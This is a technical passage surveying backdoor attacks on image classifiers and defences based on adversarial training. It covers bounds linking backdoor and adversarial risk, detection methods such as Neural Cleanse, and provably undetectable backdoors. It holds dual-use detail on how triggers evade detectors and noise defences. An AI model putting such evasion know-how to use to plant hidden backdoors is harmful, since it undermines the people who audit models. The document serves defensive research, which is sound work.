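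In their alternative, the attack maximises each wrong class's score minus the correct class's score, and training uses the perturbation with the largest difference. The weight update still minimises cross-entropy. In the CIFAR-10 training curves that Cevher presents, this method avoided robust overfitting, the gradual late decline in robustness that PGD training showed. With ten classes, it requires nine searches per image unless the attack uses a shortcut.

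Bunzel's comparison partly supports both sides. No robust model matched the best ordinary model on clean images, but the gap on CIFAR-10 has narrowed since 2018, and one model that combines a robust and a non-robust classifier came within 4.3 points. Two robust models beat the ordinary baselines for their architectures by about 0.4 points each. One of those baselines was an ImageNet model trained with an older recipe, so part of the robust model's advantage over it may come from better training in general. Current methods on the leaderboard nearly always reduce accuracy, but this doesn't prove that every future method will.

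## Does a norm ball contain the backdoor trigger?

PGD searches only inside a norm ball, so it cannot reach a triggered image that lies outside. Wei and colleagues assume that the ball contains the trigger and derive an upper limit on how often the backdoor can succeed. This limit is the theoretical basis for their repair method, which trains the backdoored model on perturbations found by PGD.

### The argument, premise by premise

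A defender has a backdoored model and a small set of clean, correctly labelled images, but knows neither the trigger nor the target label. Let T(x) be the image x with the trigger added. Two quantities matter, both measured on images that do not belong to the target class:

- The backdoor risk is the share of images for which the model assigns T(x) to the target label. It is the ASR on this set.
- The adversarial risk is the share of images for which at least one δ in the ball makes the model misclassify x + δ. It is 1 minus the true robust accuracy.

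The argument needs three premises:

1. For every image, the change T(x) − x lies in the ball.
2. Adding the trigger does not change the image's correct label.
3. The correct label is not the target label.

If the trigger works on an image x, the model gives T(x) a wrong label. Since T(x) is within the budget, it is an adversarial example, so x also counts towards the adversarial risk. This holds for every image on which the trigger works, so the backdoor risk is at most the adversarial risk.

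Premise 3 is true by definition, because the count leaves out the target class. Premise 2 usually holds, since a sticker does not turn a stop sign into a different sign. Premise 1 can fail. Wei and colleagues call it a mild assumption because attackers want triggers that people do not notice, and because some choice of p and ρ always makes the ball large enough to contain the trigger.

The bound is useful because the defender does not have to know the trigger. If a model classifies 70% of these images correctly under every perturbation in the ball, no trigger in the ball can succeed on more than 30% of them. Wei and colleagues extend the result to several triggers with different target labels, if the ball contains them all.

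But a large ball makes the bound loose. Wei and colleagues use an L∞ radius of 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255. Noise of that size makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, so even a model without a backdoor will misclassify some point in most of these balls. The adversarial risk can therefore stay high even after a repair removes the backdoor completely.

### A tighter bound from shared mistakes

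To tighten the bound, Wei and colleagues compare the repaired model with the original backdoored one. They call a perturbed image that gets the same wrong label from both models a shared adversarial example. If the trigger worked on an image x in the original model, that model gave T(x) the target label. If the trigger still works after the repair, the repaired model gives T(x) the same label, so T(x) is a shared adversarial example. The defender can therefore ignore every perturbation of x that fools only the repaired model or leads the two models to different wrong labels.

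The shortcut fails for an image on which the trigger did not work originally. If the repair somehow made the trigger work there, the two models would disagree about T(x). For such images, any adversarial example has to count. The resulting share is called the sub-adversarial risk, and it lies between the other two:

backdoor risk ≤ sub-adversarial risk ≤ adversarial risk

Suppose the trigger worked on 95 of 100 images in the original model. After the repair, 80 of those 95 still have an adversarial example in the ball, but only 10 have a shared one. Four of the other five images also have an adversarial example. The adversarial risk is 84% and the sub-adversarial risk is 14%, so the trigger can now succeed on at most 14 images.

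Universal perturbations give another chain of bounds. If the trigger adds exactly the same δ to every image, it is itself a candidate for a universal perturbation. The universal adversarial risk is the largest share of images that any single δ in the ball can make the model misclassify. It cannot exceed the ordinary adversarial risk, which allows a different δ for each image. Counting only shared mistakes, where the original model fell for the trigger, tightens this bound too:

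backdoor risk ≤ shared universal risk ≤ universal risk ≤ adversarial risk

For this chain to hold, the trigger must lie inside the norm ball and also change every image in the same way. SIG and LF change every image in the same way, except where pixel values are clipped. The other five triggers do not, so for them the proof covers only the bounds that allow a separate δ for each image.

A defender who knows the target label can tighten the bounds further by counting only perturbations that lead to that label.

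### How large real triggers are

A 20% blend moves each pixel value a fifth of the way towards the overlaid picture. All values lie between 0 and 1, so none changes by more than 0.2. The L∞ ball of radius 0.2 therefore always contains the 20% blend that Wei and colleagues tested. A ball of radius 8/255 contains it only if the two pictures differ by less than about 0.16 in every pixel value.

A patch is much larger in L∞. A white 3×3 patch on a black background changes 27 colour values by 1 each, which gives an L∞ norm of 1, an L2 norm of √27 ≈ 5.2 and an L1 norm of 27. All three exceed the usual CIFAR-10 budgets. The same patch changes nothing on a white background, but premise 1 has to hold for every image, so a single image with a dark corner where the patch goes makes it false.

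| Trigger | L∞ norm | L2 norm | Inside the L∞ ball of radius 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% blend, 32×32 image | At most 0.2 | At most 11.1 | Always |
| White 3×3 patch on black | 1 | 5.2 | No |
| White 3×3 patch on mid-grey | 0.5 | 2.6 | No |
| WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.172 on average | Not reported | On average |
| WaNet, Tiny ImageNet | 0.348 on average | Not reported | Not on average |

The WaNet figures come from Wei and colleagues. Even the CIFAR-10 average does not establish premise 1, because some images probably exceed 0.2. Warping moves pixels, so a value near a sharp edge can change a lot.

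The attacker can also strengthen the trigger after training. The test strengths of 30 and 80 that Barni and colleagues used on MNIST correspond to L∞ norms of about 0.12 and 0.31. A defender who chose a radius of 0.2 after finding the poisoned training images would have covered only the weaker trigger.

### Repairs with the trigger outside the ball

With a radius of 0.2, the repair by Wei and colleagues cut WaNet's ASR on CIFAR-10 from 89.7% to 1.0%, but it failed on Tiny ImageNet, where WaNet's ASR started at 99.5%. Wei and colleagues attribute the failure to the size of the trigger and call this an important weakness of defences based on adversarial training. The backdoor could be removed, since Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a possible trigger and trains the model to ignore it, cut the ASR to 0.2% in the same test.

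The two repairs differed in more than the trigger's size. Wei and colleagues trained for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but for only 20 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200.

Their own results include stronger evidence that size is not the full explanation. They repeated the CIFAR-10 repair with the radius and the step size halved to 0.1. The figures are ASR in percent.

| Attack | Before repair | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.1 |
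|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Blended | 99.9 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| WaNet | 89.7 | 1.0 | 3.1 |

The average WaNet trigger is 1.72 times the ball's radius on CIFAR-10 (radius 0.1), where the repair worked, and 1.74 times the radius on Tiny ImageNet (radius 0.2), where it failed. With ratios this close, something other than the trigger's size relative to the ball must have contributed to the failure.

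The BadNets row supports the same conclusion. A white patch lies outside both balls unless the corner beneath it is already bright, yet the repair removed the backdoor at either radius. The repair also worked with an L2 radius of 5, leaving an ASR of 1.1%, and with an L1 radius of 300, leaving 1.3%. The L1 ball contains the patch, and the L2 ball contains it except on the darkest corners.

Some backdoors might disappear under any further training on clean images. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons according to their activations and then fine-tunes the model without perturbations, cut WaNet's ASR on CIFAR-10 to 1.1%. WaNet's removal at radius 0.1 is therefore weak evidence that the perturbations mattered. But fine-pruning left ASR at 57.1% for BadNets and 99.3% for Blended, so the perturbations were probably the main reason those two backdoors were removed.

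### Why containment may be unnecessary

The proof shows that the bound holds if the norm ball contains the trigger, but a repair may work even if it doesn't. A model may also respond to a weaker version of the trigger, or to another pattern that activates the same internal features, and PGD may find that instead.

Suppose a model switches to the target label whenever the total brightness added to the 27 patch values exceeds 5. Placing the full white patch on a black background adds 27. Adding 0.2 to each value gives a total of 5.4, which is also enough, and this smaller perturbation lies inside the ball. PGD can therefore find a perturbation that activates the backdoor without reaching the real trigger.

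Whether the full patch still works depends on how training corrects the mistake. If the model stops using those 27 values as evidence for the target label, the full patch stops working too. If the model only raises its threshold from 5 to 6, the small perturbation fails but the full patch still works. The results on CIFAR-10 suggest that something closer to the first outcome is common, but no theorem guarantees it.

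A ball that contains the trigger did not ensure complete removal of the backdoor either. Blended is the only trigger in the table that certainly lies inside the ball of radius 0.2, yet it had the highest ASR of the seven CIFAR-10 attacks after the repair.

### Two gaps between the proof and the method

PGD can underestimate the adversarial risk, so the backdoor risk may be higher than PGD's estimate. If PGD fools the repaired model on 5% of images but the true adversarial risk is 40%, the trigger might still work on up to 40% of images.

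Wei and colleagues use a fast, coarse search, with five steps of size 0.2 in a ball of radius 0.2. If such a search starts from a zero perturbation, each value of the perturbation can only be −0.2, 0 or 0.2 after any step, unless it is clipped to the valid pixel range. Certification would cover the perturbations that the search misses, but its bounds are seldom tight even at much smaller radii.

The other gap arises because the defender cannot compute the sub-adversarial risk without knowing the target label and the images on which the trigger originally worked. Wei and colleagues instead use the shared adversarial risk, which is the fraction of all clean images, including those of the target class, for which some δ in the ball makes the original and repaired models predict the same wrong label. It misses any image on which the trigger failed against the original model but works against the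 repaired one.

They show that this omission lowers the figure by at most 1 minus the original ASR. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, this limit is 5 percentage points. For BadNets on GTSRB, a set of German road signs, the original ASR was only 59.3%, so the limit is about 41 points. The repair still reduced the ASR there to 0.01%.

Including the target class also dilutes the average. If c is the target class's share of the clean images, the two corrections together give

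backdoor risk ≤ shared adversarial risk / (1 − c) + (1 − original ASR)

With c = 0.1, a shared adversarial risk of 2% and an original ASR of 95%, the backdoor risk is at most 2.2% + 5% = 7.2%. The repair can lower only the 2.2%, because the 5% comes from the original ASR, which is fixed before the repair begins. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure that 5%.

The inequality also applies only to the images in the clean set. Because a count of errors has no useful gradient, the method trains on smooth losses instead of these risks.

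### Adversarial training on poisoned data

So far the defender has had clean images. Someone who trains a model from scratch on images from the internet may unknowingly include poisoned ones. PGD then searches around the poisoned images too, and the weight update trains the model on whatever labels the attacker left on them. The bound still applies to the trained model, but the usual training radii are far too small to contain a patch.

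Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that adversarial training made backdoors easier to plant. They put a small sticker in the bottom-right corner of some images of the target class and left the labels correct. The sticker measured 3×3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21×21 on ImageNet. The L∞ radius for PGD was 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

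| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1 | 0 | 17.2 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8 | 93.4 | 67.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0 | 0 | 64.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3 | 48.9 | 99.9 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5 | 18.4 | 65.4 |

The attack often failed under ordinary training because it was deliberately weak. Adversarial training made the hard-to-learn trigger easy to learn. Even a single-pixel sticker's success rate rose from 31.1% to 69.8% on CIFAR-10. Weng and colleagues saw the same trend with L2 perturbations, FGSM in place of PGD, wider networks, and interval bound propagation, a training method that yields certified robustness.

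Weng and colleagues base their explanation on saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the prediction. The adversarially trained network relied more on large, visible shapes and less on fine patterns that a small perturbation can erase. A sticker is hard to erase and appears only on images of the target class, so such a network would tend to rely on it. This explanation is incomplete, because adversarial training also made a trigger that they class as non-robust more effective, raising it from 33.5% to 72.4%. That trigger only removed the blue channel from a small region.

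The NeurIPS meta-review of *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020) recommended the narrower claim that robust models learn triggers more readily when the poisoned images are correctly labelled. This claim fits the experiments better, since all the adversarially trained networks learned from correctly labelled images. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, still say that several empirical studies have generally observed the broader trade-off.

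Adversarial training also affected other defences. On CIFAR-10, a filter that clusters training images by their activations cut backdoor success from 100% to 0.7% in an ordinary network, but only from 99.9% to 97.5% in an adversarially trained one. Neural Cleanse worked better on the adversarially trained network, where a complex watermark still succeeded 1.2% of the time after the defence, compared with 39.3% in the ordinary network. In both comparisons, the ordinary network was trained on mislabelled images and the adversarially trained network on correctly labelled ones, so the training method may not account for the whole difference.

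### When the ball contains a mislabelled trigger

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, found the opposite on MNIST. Their trigger was a faint X in the top-left corner with an L∞ norm of at most 0.3. They trained with PGD at a radius of 0.3, so the ball contained the trigger. They also mislabeled the poisoned digits. The table shows the results for target digit 0, in percent.

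| Poisoned share of the training set | 0 | 5 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor success, ordinary training | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Backdoor success, adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Training error, adversarial training | 2 | 7 | 17 | 22 | 33 |
| Training error under PGD, adversarial training | 9 | 13 | 24 | 27 | 41 |

Across all ten target digits, backdoor success under adversarial training never exceeded 6%.

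The wrong labels help to explain this. If a 7 carries the X and the label 0, the same 7 without the X is at most 0.3 away, so it lies in the ball around the poisoned image. To fit the poisoned label throughout that ball, the model would have to classify an ordinary 7 as a 0, which conflicts with the clean training images. The model failed to fit most of the poisoned images, and its training error rose by almost exactly their share of the data.

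Manoj and Blum prove a general version of this result. The learner must know a set of perturbations that contains the trigger and never changes the correct label, and must be able to minimise the worst-case error over that set exactly. With enough data and a model class of limited complexity, the learner then gets either a classifier that resists the backdoor or a training error high enough to reveal the poisoning. They acknowledge that their MNIST experiment may not meet these conditions.

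### The type and size of the perturbation

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images with L∞, L2, perceptual and spatial perturbations, each at several sizes. A spatial perturbation moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values. The patch in the table is a 3×3 checkerboard on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, and the Blended images are mislabelled.

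| Trigger | Training perturbation | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | L∞, 12/255 | About 80% | 100% |
| Patch | L∞, 16/255 | About 70% | Near 0% |
| Patch | Spatial, 0.025 | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| Blended | None | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Blended | L∞, 4/255 | 87.2% | 4.6% |
| Blended | Random noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 86.9% | 56.9% |

The patch became more effective as the radius grew to 12/255, as Weng and colleagues would predict. At 16/255 it became less effective, but by then the model had lost much of its clean accuracy. Spatial training stopped the patch with less loss of clean accuracy, perhaps because moving pixels distorts a checkerboard. Spatial training was much less effective against Blended. Every type of perturbation easily stopped WaNet.

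The last row compares PGD with random noise at almost the same clean accuracy. The noise left an ASR of 56.9%, so searching for damaging perturbations clearly helped more than adding noise.

Gao and colleagues then combined L∞ training at 2/255 with spatial training. Over seven versions of the attacks on CIFAR-10, this cut the average ASR from 97.2% to 2.4% and clean accuracy from 94.4% to 81.6%. They also optimised poisoned images to survive L∞ training, but the ASR stayed below 3%. They suspect their optimiser failed on a difficult problem, so a better attack might succeed.

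### How far the results agree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the triggers and labels. A training perturbation of 8/255 cannot erase a bright sticker from an image of the target class or draw one on an image of another class, so the sticker remained a reliable sign of the target class during Weng and colleagues' training. Manoj and Blum's X was faint enough for the attack to add or remove, and the wrong labels on the digits marked with it conflicted with the labels on the clean digits.

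Gao and colleagues found that L∞ training alone was ineffective against a patch trigger even when the patched examples were mislabelled.

How widely the trigger spreads probably matters as well. In a model that adds up the trigger's contributions over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, a blend that raises every value by 0.03 contributes about 92, and an L∞ perturbation of 4/255 can cancel 48 of that, roughly half. A white patch on black contributes 27, and the same perturbation can cancel only 0.4 of it on the patch itself. This would explain why L∞ training at 4/255 weakened Blended so much, even though a ball that small would not contain this blend.

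Two results still conflict directly. At a radius of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, Weng and colleagues measured 100% backdoor success, with a clean accuracy of 62.8%, whereas Gao and colleagues found almost no backdoor success. The two groups used different networks and stickers. Their poisoning rates may have been the same, although Weng and colleagues give 5% of training examples and Gao and colleagues 0.5%. Weng and colleagues poisoned only the target class, and one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes holds only about 0.1% of the images, so on ImageNet the 5% must refer to the target class alone. If the same is true on CIFAR-10, both groups poisoned 0.5% of the training set, and the rate cannot explain the conflict. None of the three studies varied the labels, the trigger's size and the network one at a time, so the radius at which L∞ training begins to protect against a patch is unknown.

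## Using the search to tell whether a model has a backdoor

If a trigger works on nearly every image, a change no larger than the trigger can move nearly every image into the target class. Changes that small are not guaranteed to work for the other labels. A defender who does not know the trigger can therefore run PGD on clean images and look for a label that is unusually easy to reach. PGD also finds adversarial examples in clean models, so reaching a label does not by itself prove that the model has a backdoor. The defender has to compare the labels with one another, or the suspect model with clean ones.

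### What a defender can measure

| Sign | Measurement | Expected effect of a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Final label | Run untargeted attacks and count the wrong labels | The target label gets far more than its share |
| Effort per label | Run targeted attacks at several radii and find the smallest that works | The target label needs a much smaller radius |
| Similarity | Compare the perturbations found for different images | Those leading to the target label resemble one another |
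| Neurons | Compare activations inside the network | Perturbed images activate the neurons that respond to the trigger |

Some backdoored models disproportionately misclassify clean images as the target label, so a defender could skip the search and save compute by counting these errors for each label. Wang, Yao and colleagues tried this in *Neural Cleanse*, but it consistently failed on a backdoored classifier of German road signs.

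### Where untargeted attacks end

In *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) ran untargeted attacks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. In a clean model, the resulting labels were spread about evenly over the ten classes. Models with a WaNet backdoor assigned the target label to more than 40% of the adversarial examples, whichever class the attacker had chosen. Blended and SIG backdoors produced the same pattern.

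In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with PGD and with C&W, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation. They found the same pattern under both the L2 and L∞ norms, and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

The result also held for all-to-all backdoors, which move each class to the next one instead of sending every image to a single target. With these backdoors, a count over all images could look perfectly even, so the defender has to count separately for each true class. Those counts are probably uneven in clean models too, since an attack is likely to turn a cat into a dog more often than into a truck.

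Both groups used the finding to repair models, and neither measured how often a rule based on these counts would flag a clean model. Mu and colleagues also tuned the perturbation settings for each backdoor, which a defender cannot do without knowing the attack.

### Whether the same neurons respond

Mu and colleagues conclude that a backdoored model's adversarial examples activate the same neurons as its triggered images. They infer this from the outputs of the last convolutional layer, called features, without identifying individual neurons. For WaNet, the features of the backdoored model's adversarial examples were an average L2 distance of 15.9 from those of a triggered image, compared with 48.1 for the clean model's adversarial examples.

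Niu and colleagues instead measured distances from the backdoored model's adversarial example, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and also testing on GTSRB.

| Backdoor | CIFAR-10: to clean model's adversarial example | CIFAR-10: to triggered image | GTSRB: to clean model's adversarial example | GTSRB: to triggered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.09 | 0.97 | 1.18 | 0.87 |
| SIG | 1.86 | 0.93 | 1.41 | 0.33 |
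| Blended | 1.60 | 0.82 | 1.10 | 0.22 |
| Input-Aware | 1.64 | 0.75 | 1.45 | 1.06 |
| WaNet | 2.64 | 0.90 | 1.84 | 1.10 |

The triggered image is closer in all ten comparisons, but the labels may explain part of this. Features this late in a network tend to cluster by predicted class, and many of the backdoored model's adversarial examples have the same predicted label as the triggered images. Their features could therefore be close even if the model assigns that label for different reasons. A fairer control would be adversarial examples for the clean model that it also classifies as the target class.

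### What the theorem guarantees

Niu and colleagues also give a theorem, which first appeared in the 2022 paper, for a linear classifier and a trigger that adds the same pattern P to every image. The attacker poisons ℓ training images. If δ_P is the part of the adversarial perturbation δ that points along P, then under certain conditions on the margin and the budget

|δ_P| / |δ| ≥ cA / √(c²A² + (A + B)²)

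Here c = √2 − 1, A = ℓ|P|², and B is a positive term that shrinks as the classifier's margin on clean images grows. The right-hand side is at most c/√(c² + 1) ≈ 0.38, which it approaches as B becomes negligible. The theorem therefore never guarantees an angle smaller than 67.5 degrees between the perturbation and the trigger.

The bound is too weak to show that the two are very similar, though Niu and colleagues interpret the result that way. A cosine of 0.38 would still be a clear trace of the trigger, because a random direction in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the trigger. The theorem does not cover deep networks or non-additive triggers such as WaNet.

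### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest pattern that sends nearly all images to a given label. It replaces part of each image x with a pattern p, using a mask m whose values lie between 0 and 1:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

For each possible target label t, it chooses m and p to minimise

L(θ, x′, t) + λ‖m‖₁

The search adjusts the weight λ so that more than 99% of the clean images still end up in class t. Neural Cleanse therefore minimises the size of the perturbation at a fixed success rate, whereas PGD maximises the loss at a fixed size. Neural Cleanse also uses one mask and one pattern for all images, so its result is a kind of universal perturbation.

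Neural Cleanse measures a trigger's size by the sum of its mask's entries. Replacing a 3×3 patch gives a sum of 9, however much the colours change, whereas a 20% blend over a 32×32 image gives 0.2 × 1,024 ≈ 205. Under the L∞ norm, a white patch on black is larger than the blend. Neural Cleanse is therefore better suited to small, bright triggers, and an L∞ search to faint ones that cover the whole image.

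The search gives one mask size per label, and an outlier test then checks whether any of them is unusually small:

1. Find the median of the mask sizes.
2. Find the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from that median.
3. Divide each label's distance from the median by 1.4826 × MAD to get its anomaly index.
4. Flag any label whose mask is smaller than the median and whose index exceeds 2.

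The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Suppose five labels have mask sizes of 16, 50, 60, 65 and 80. The median is 60, the distances from it are 44, 10, 0, 5 and 20, and the MAD is 10. The smallest mask has an index of 44/14.8 ≈ 3.0, so the test flags its label. The largest has an index of only 1.3, and the test would ignore it anyway because its size is above the median.

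Wang, Yao and colleagues compared six backdoored models with clean versions of the same models. All the backdoored models had an index above 3, and all the clean ones were below 2. The reconstructed masks were smaller than the real triggers (12 compared with 16 on MNIST, and 311 compared with 3,481 on one face recognition model), so a model can evidently respond to much less than the full trigger.

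They also looked at individual neurons in the second-to-last layer. The backdoor still worked when they set all but the 1% that responded most strongly to it to zero. Across the six models, the reconstructed triggers raised the average activation of these neurons to between 3.5 and 7.3 times its level on clean images. This is more direct evidence of shared neurons than a distance between features, though the perturbations did not come from PGD.

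Searching every label is slow. A face recognition model with 1,283 labels took 5.2 hours, which dropping unpromising labels early reduced to 1.3.

### Comparing single-image and universal perturbations

*Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) looks for perturbations that are similar to each other rather than small. For each label k, the detector finds a universal perturbation that changes the predictions for images outside class k but not for those inside it. It also finds a separate perturbation for each outside image that makes the model classify that image as k. If k is the target label, both searches should end up using the backdoor, so the perturbations they find should be similar.

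The detector adds both perturbations to the same image and calculates the cosine similarity of the resulting features. It flags the model if the median similarity for any label is at least 0.7. Like Neural Cleanse, it searches for a mask and a pattern with an L1 penalty, so the search is not PGD in a fixed ball. It needs only five clean images per class on CIFAR-10 and on a nine-class subset of ImageNet, and two per class on GTSRB.

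The test used 85 clean and 85 backdoored models with three network architectures.

| Detector | Clean models flagged | Backdoored models missed |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of perturbations | 1 of 85 (1.2%) | 3 of 85 (3.5%) |
| Neural Cleanse | 31 of 85 (36%) | 37 of 85 (44%) |

The low error rates depend partly on the threshold. For thresholds between 0.54 and 0.896, Wang, Zhang and colleagues claim only that the detector correctly identifies over 76.5% of the backdoored models and over 82% of the clean ones. The triggers were also favourable to the detector. They were mostly small shapes and watermarks that the attacker had put on at least 10% of the training images.

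### Learning what a backdoor looks like

*Cassandra* (Zhang, Mian and colleagues, 2020) came closer to using a fixed norm ball. It computed universal perturbations bounded in L∞ and L2 for each model, then trained a neural network to distinguish the perturbations of clean models from those of backdoored ones. The network also received a measure of attack difficulty, the perturbation's L1 norm divided by its success rate.

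The experiments used two early sets of models from TrojAI, a detection challenge run with the US standards agency NIST. Half the models in each set had a backdoor, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Models | Cassandra | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 900 models | 94.4% | 76.6% |
| TrojAI round 0, 200 models | 92.5% | 67.5% |
| TrojAI round 1, 1,000 models | 92.0% | 74.0% |

The radius had only a modest effect. In one comparison, raising the L∞ radius fourfold increased accuracy from 87.5% to 92.5%, and raising it further did not help.

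Attack difficulty can also identify the target label. Zhang and colleagues ran FGSM for each class and looked for an outlier. In their TrojAI example, difficulty identified the correct class, while the L1 norm alone did not.

Training a detector requires many models already known to have a backdoor or to be clean, and the detector may be less accurate on other kinds of models. In the MNIST experiment, a detector trained on one of two trigger types was still right at least 90% of the time on the other, but real attacks vary much more than these two types do.

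### False alarms

Clean models have universal perturbations too, and some of their labels are easy to reach for ordinary reasons. For example, a class may have a simple distinguishing feature that a small pattern can imitate on any image. When Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 23 labels in the backdoored 1,283-label face model, Wang, Yao and colleagues said those labels really were more vulnerable than the rest. Such vulnerability is useful to know about, but it isn't evidence that somebody planted a backdoor.

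Testing many labels also produces false alarms by chance. If the mask sizes of a clean model followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% would fall far enough below the median for Neural Cleanse to flag them. A model with ten labels would have about a one in five chance of at least one false alarm, and a model with 1,283 labels would average about 29. The 23 wrongly flagged labels are close to that average. But the clean version of the same face model had none, so the normal distribution is only a rough guide.

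When backdoors are rare, even a very accurate detector can flag more clean models than backdoored ones. Suppose 1 in 100 downloaded models has a backdoor, and a detector has the 1.2% false alarm rate and 3.5% miss rate in the table above. Among 10,000 models, it would flag about 96 with backdoors and about 116 without.

### Missed backdoors

PGD misses a trigger outside the ball unless some weaker pattern inside it also activates the backdoor. It may also miss a trigger inside the ball, because the gradient may not lead there. If the neurons that recognise a trigger output zero until most of it is present, the gradient gives no information about which pixels to change, as in the MNIST model whose robustness PGD overestimated.

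Neural Cleanse can miss triggers that differ from image to image, because it looks for one fixed pattern. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Mu and colleagues, it left the ASR of the Input-Aware and WaNet backdoors unchanged at 99.2% and 99.5%. It also failed on the all-to-all versions of all five attacks, where no single label is easy to reach from every class. On Tiny ImageNet, however, Mu and colleagues found that it cut WaNet's ASR from 99.9% to 34.2%, and Wei and colleagues found an even larger drop in their test.

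An attacker can also plant a trigger that works only on inputs from certain classes. The mask needed to move inputs from every other class to the target label may then be large, so the target label no longer stands out. Wang, Yao and colleagues propose a modified search for this case.

Unreliable backdoors are also harder to detect. Wang, Zhang and colleagues varied the poisoning rate and measured the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen clean one. They also tested a detector that needs no real images. It starts from random images or noise, searches for a pattern that strongly activates the network's neurons, and checks whether one label's score rises sharply.

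| Poisoning rate | ASR | AUC, comparing perturbations | AUC, no real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 30% | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 0.7% | 65% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1% | 82% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 99% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A backdoor that works 30% of the time could still be worth having for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that no efficient detector, including any based on PGD, can detect some backdoors. In their definition, a dishonest trainer produces a classifier and a secret key, and anyone with the key can flip the label of any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one.

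One construction works for any model and uses digital signatures, which are easy to check but infeasible to forge without the key. The backdoored model changes its answer only when the input carries a valid signature, hidden in details such as the last digits of a number. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ. This guarantee covers only detectors that query the model without seeing its weights. PGD normally uses the weights, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

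Another construction is undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that turns an input x into many features of the form

cos(2π(g · x + b))

In this method, the trainer draws each vector g and each number b at random and trains only a linear classifier on the features. The dishonest trainer draws the vectors g so that, for a secret vector s, every g · s is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to x then shifts each angle by roughly an odd multiple of π. This reverses the sign of every cosine and therefore of the classifier's score, so the label flips.

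Spotting the hidden pattern in the vectors g would mean solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. An efficient solution would also yield efficient quantum algorithms for lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. Since PGD is efficient, its results cannot differ noticeably between the backdoored model and a clean one. PGD may find adversarial examples in both, but they would not show which model has the backdoor.

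The proof depends on that hardness assumption and on the trainer controlling the random draw. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, under a different assumption. They leave open which other training methods allow such backdoors. The deep image classifiers in the detection experiments learn all their layers, so this proof does not cover them.

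Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the Fourier version of the backdoor with ordinary numerical software in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. They found no difference between the backdoored models and clean ones in their statistical tests.

Detection is possible for some types of model. According to Głuch and colleagues, Christiano and others showed in 2024 that a defence exists whenever the class of possible models has bounded VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity. They also constructed other classes for which finding a defence is computationally infeasible.

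Undetectable backdoors also limit what anyone can certify about robustness. Suppose a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers, but allowed an undetectable backdoor. A dishonest trainer could then deliver a classifier with an adversarial example for every input, and no efficient test could distinguish it from a robust one.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest neutralising a possible backdoor without detecting it, by adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers. The user must know roughly how much the trigger can change an input. An attacker who knows what noise to expect can design a trigger that still works despite it, and the noise needed to stop a large trigger may make the model useless on clean inputs.

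## Removing a backdoor by training on the perturbations found

A defender who suspects a backdoor can try to repair the model without first proving it exists. As before, the defender has the model's weights and a small clean dataset, but knows neither the trigger nor the target label. The clean set is too small to train a new model. In most CIFAR-10 experiments it holds 2,500 to 5,000 images, compared with 50,000 in the full training set. A good repair brings the ASR close to zero and leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged.

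The simplest repair is fine-tuning, or continuing ordinary training on the clean images, but it is unreliable. In tests by Mu and colleagues, fine-tuning cut the BadNets ASR on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 6.5%, but left it at 99.3% on Tiny ImageNet. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) describes two other studies that found fine-tuning largely ineffective. In one of them, the weights measured hardly changed in size. A backdoored model already classifies clean images well, so their loss is low and training on them barely changes the weights. Perturbed images have a high loss, and a backdoored model assigns many of them to the target label, so training on them should do more to weaken the backdoor.

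### Plain adversarial fine-tuning

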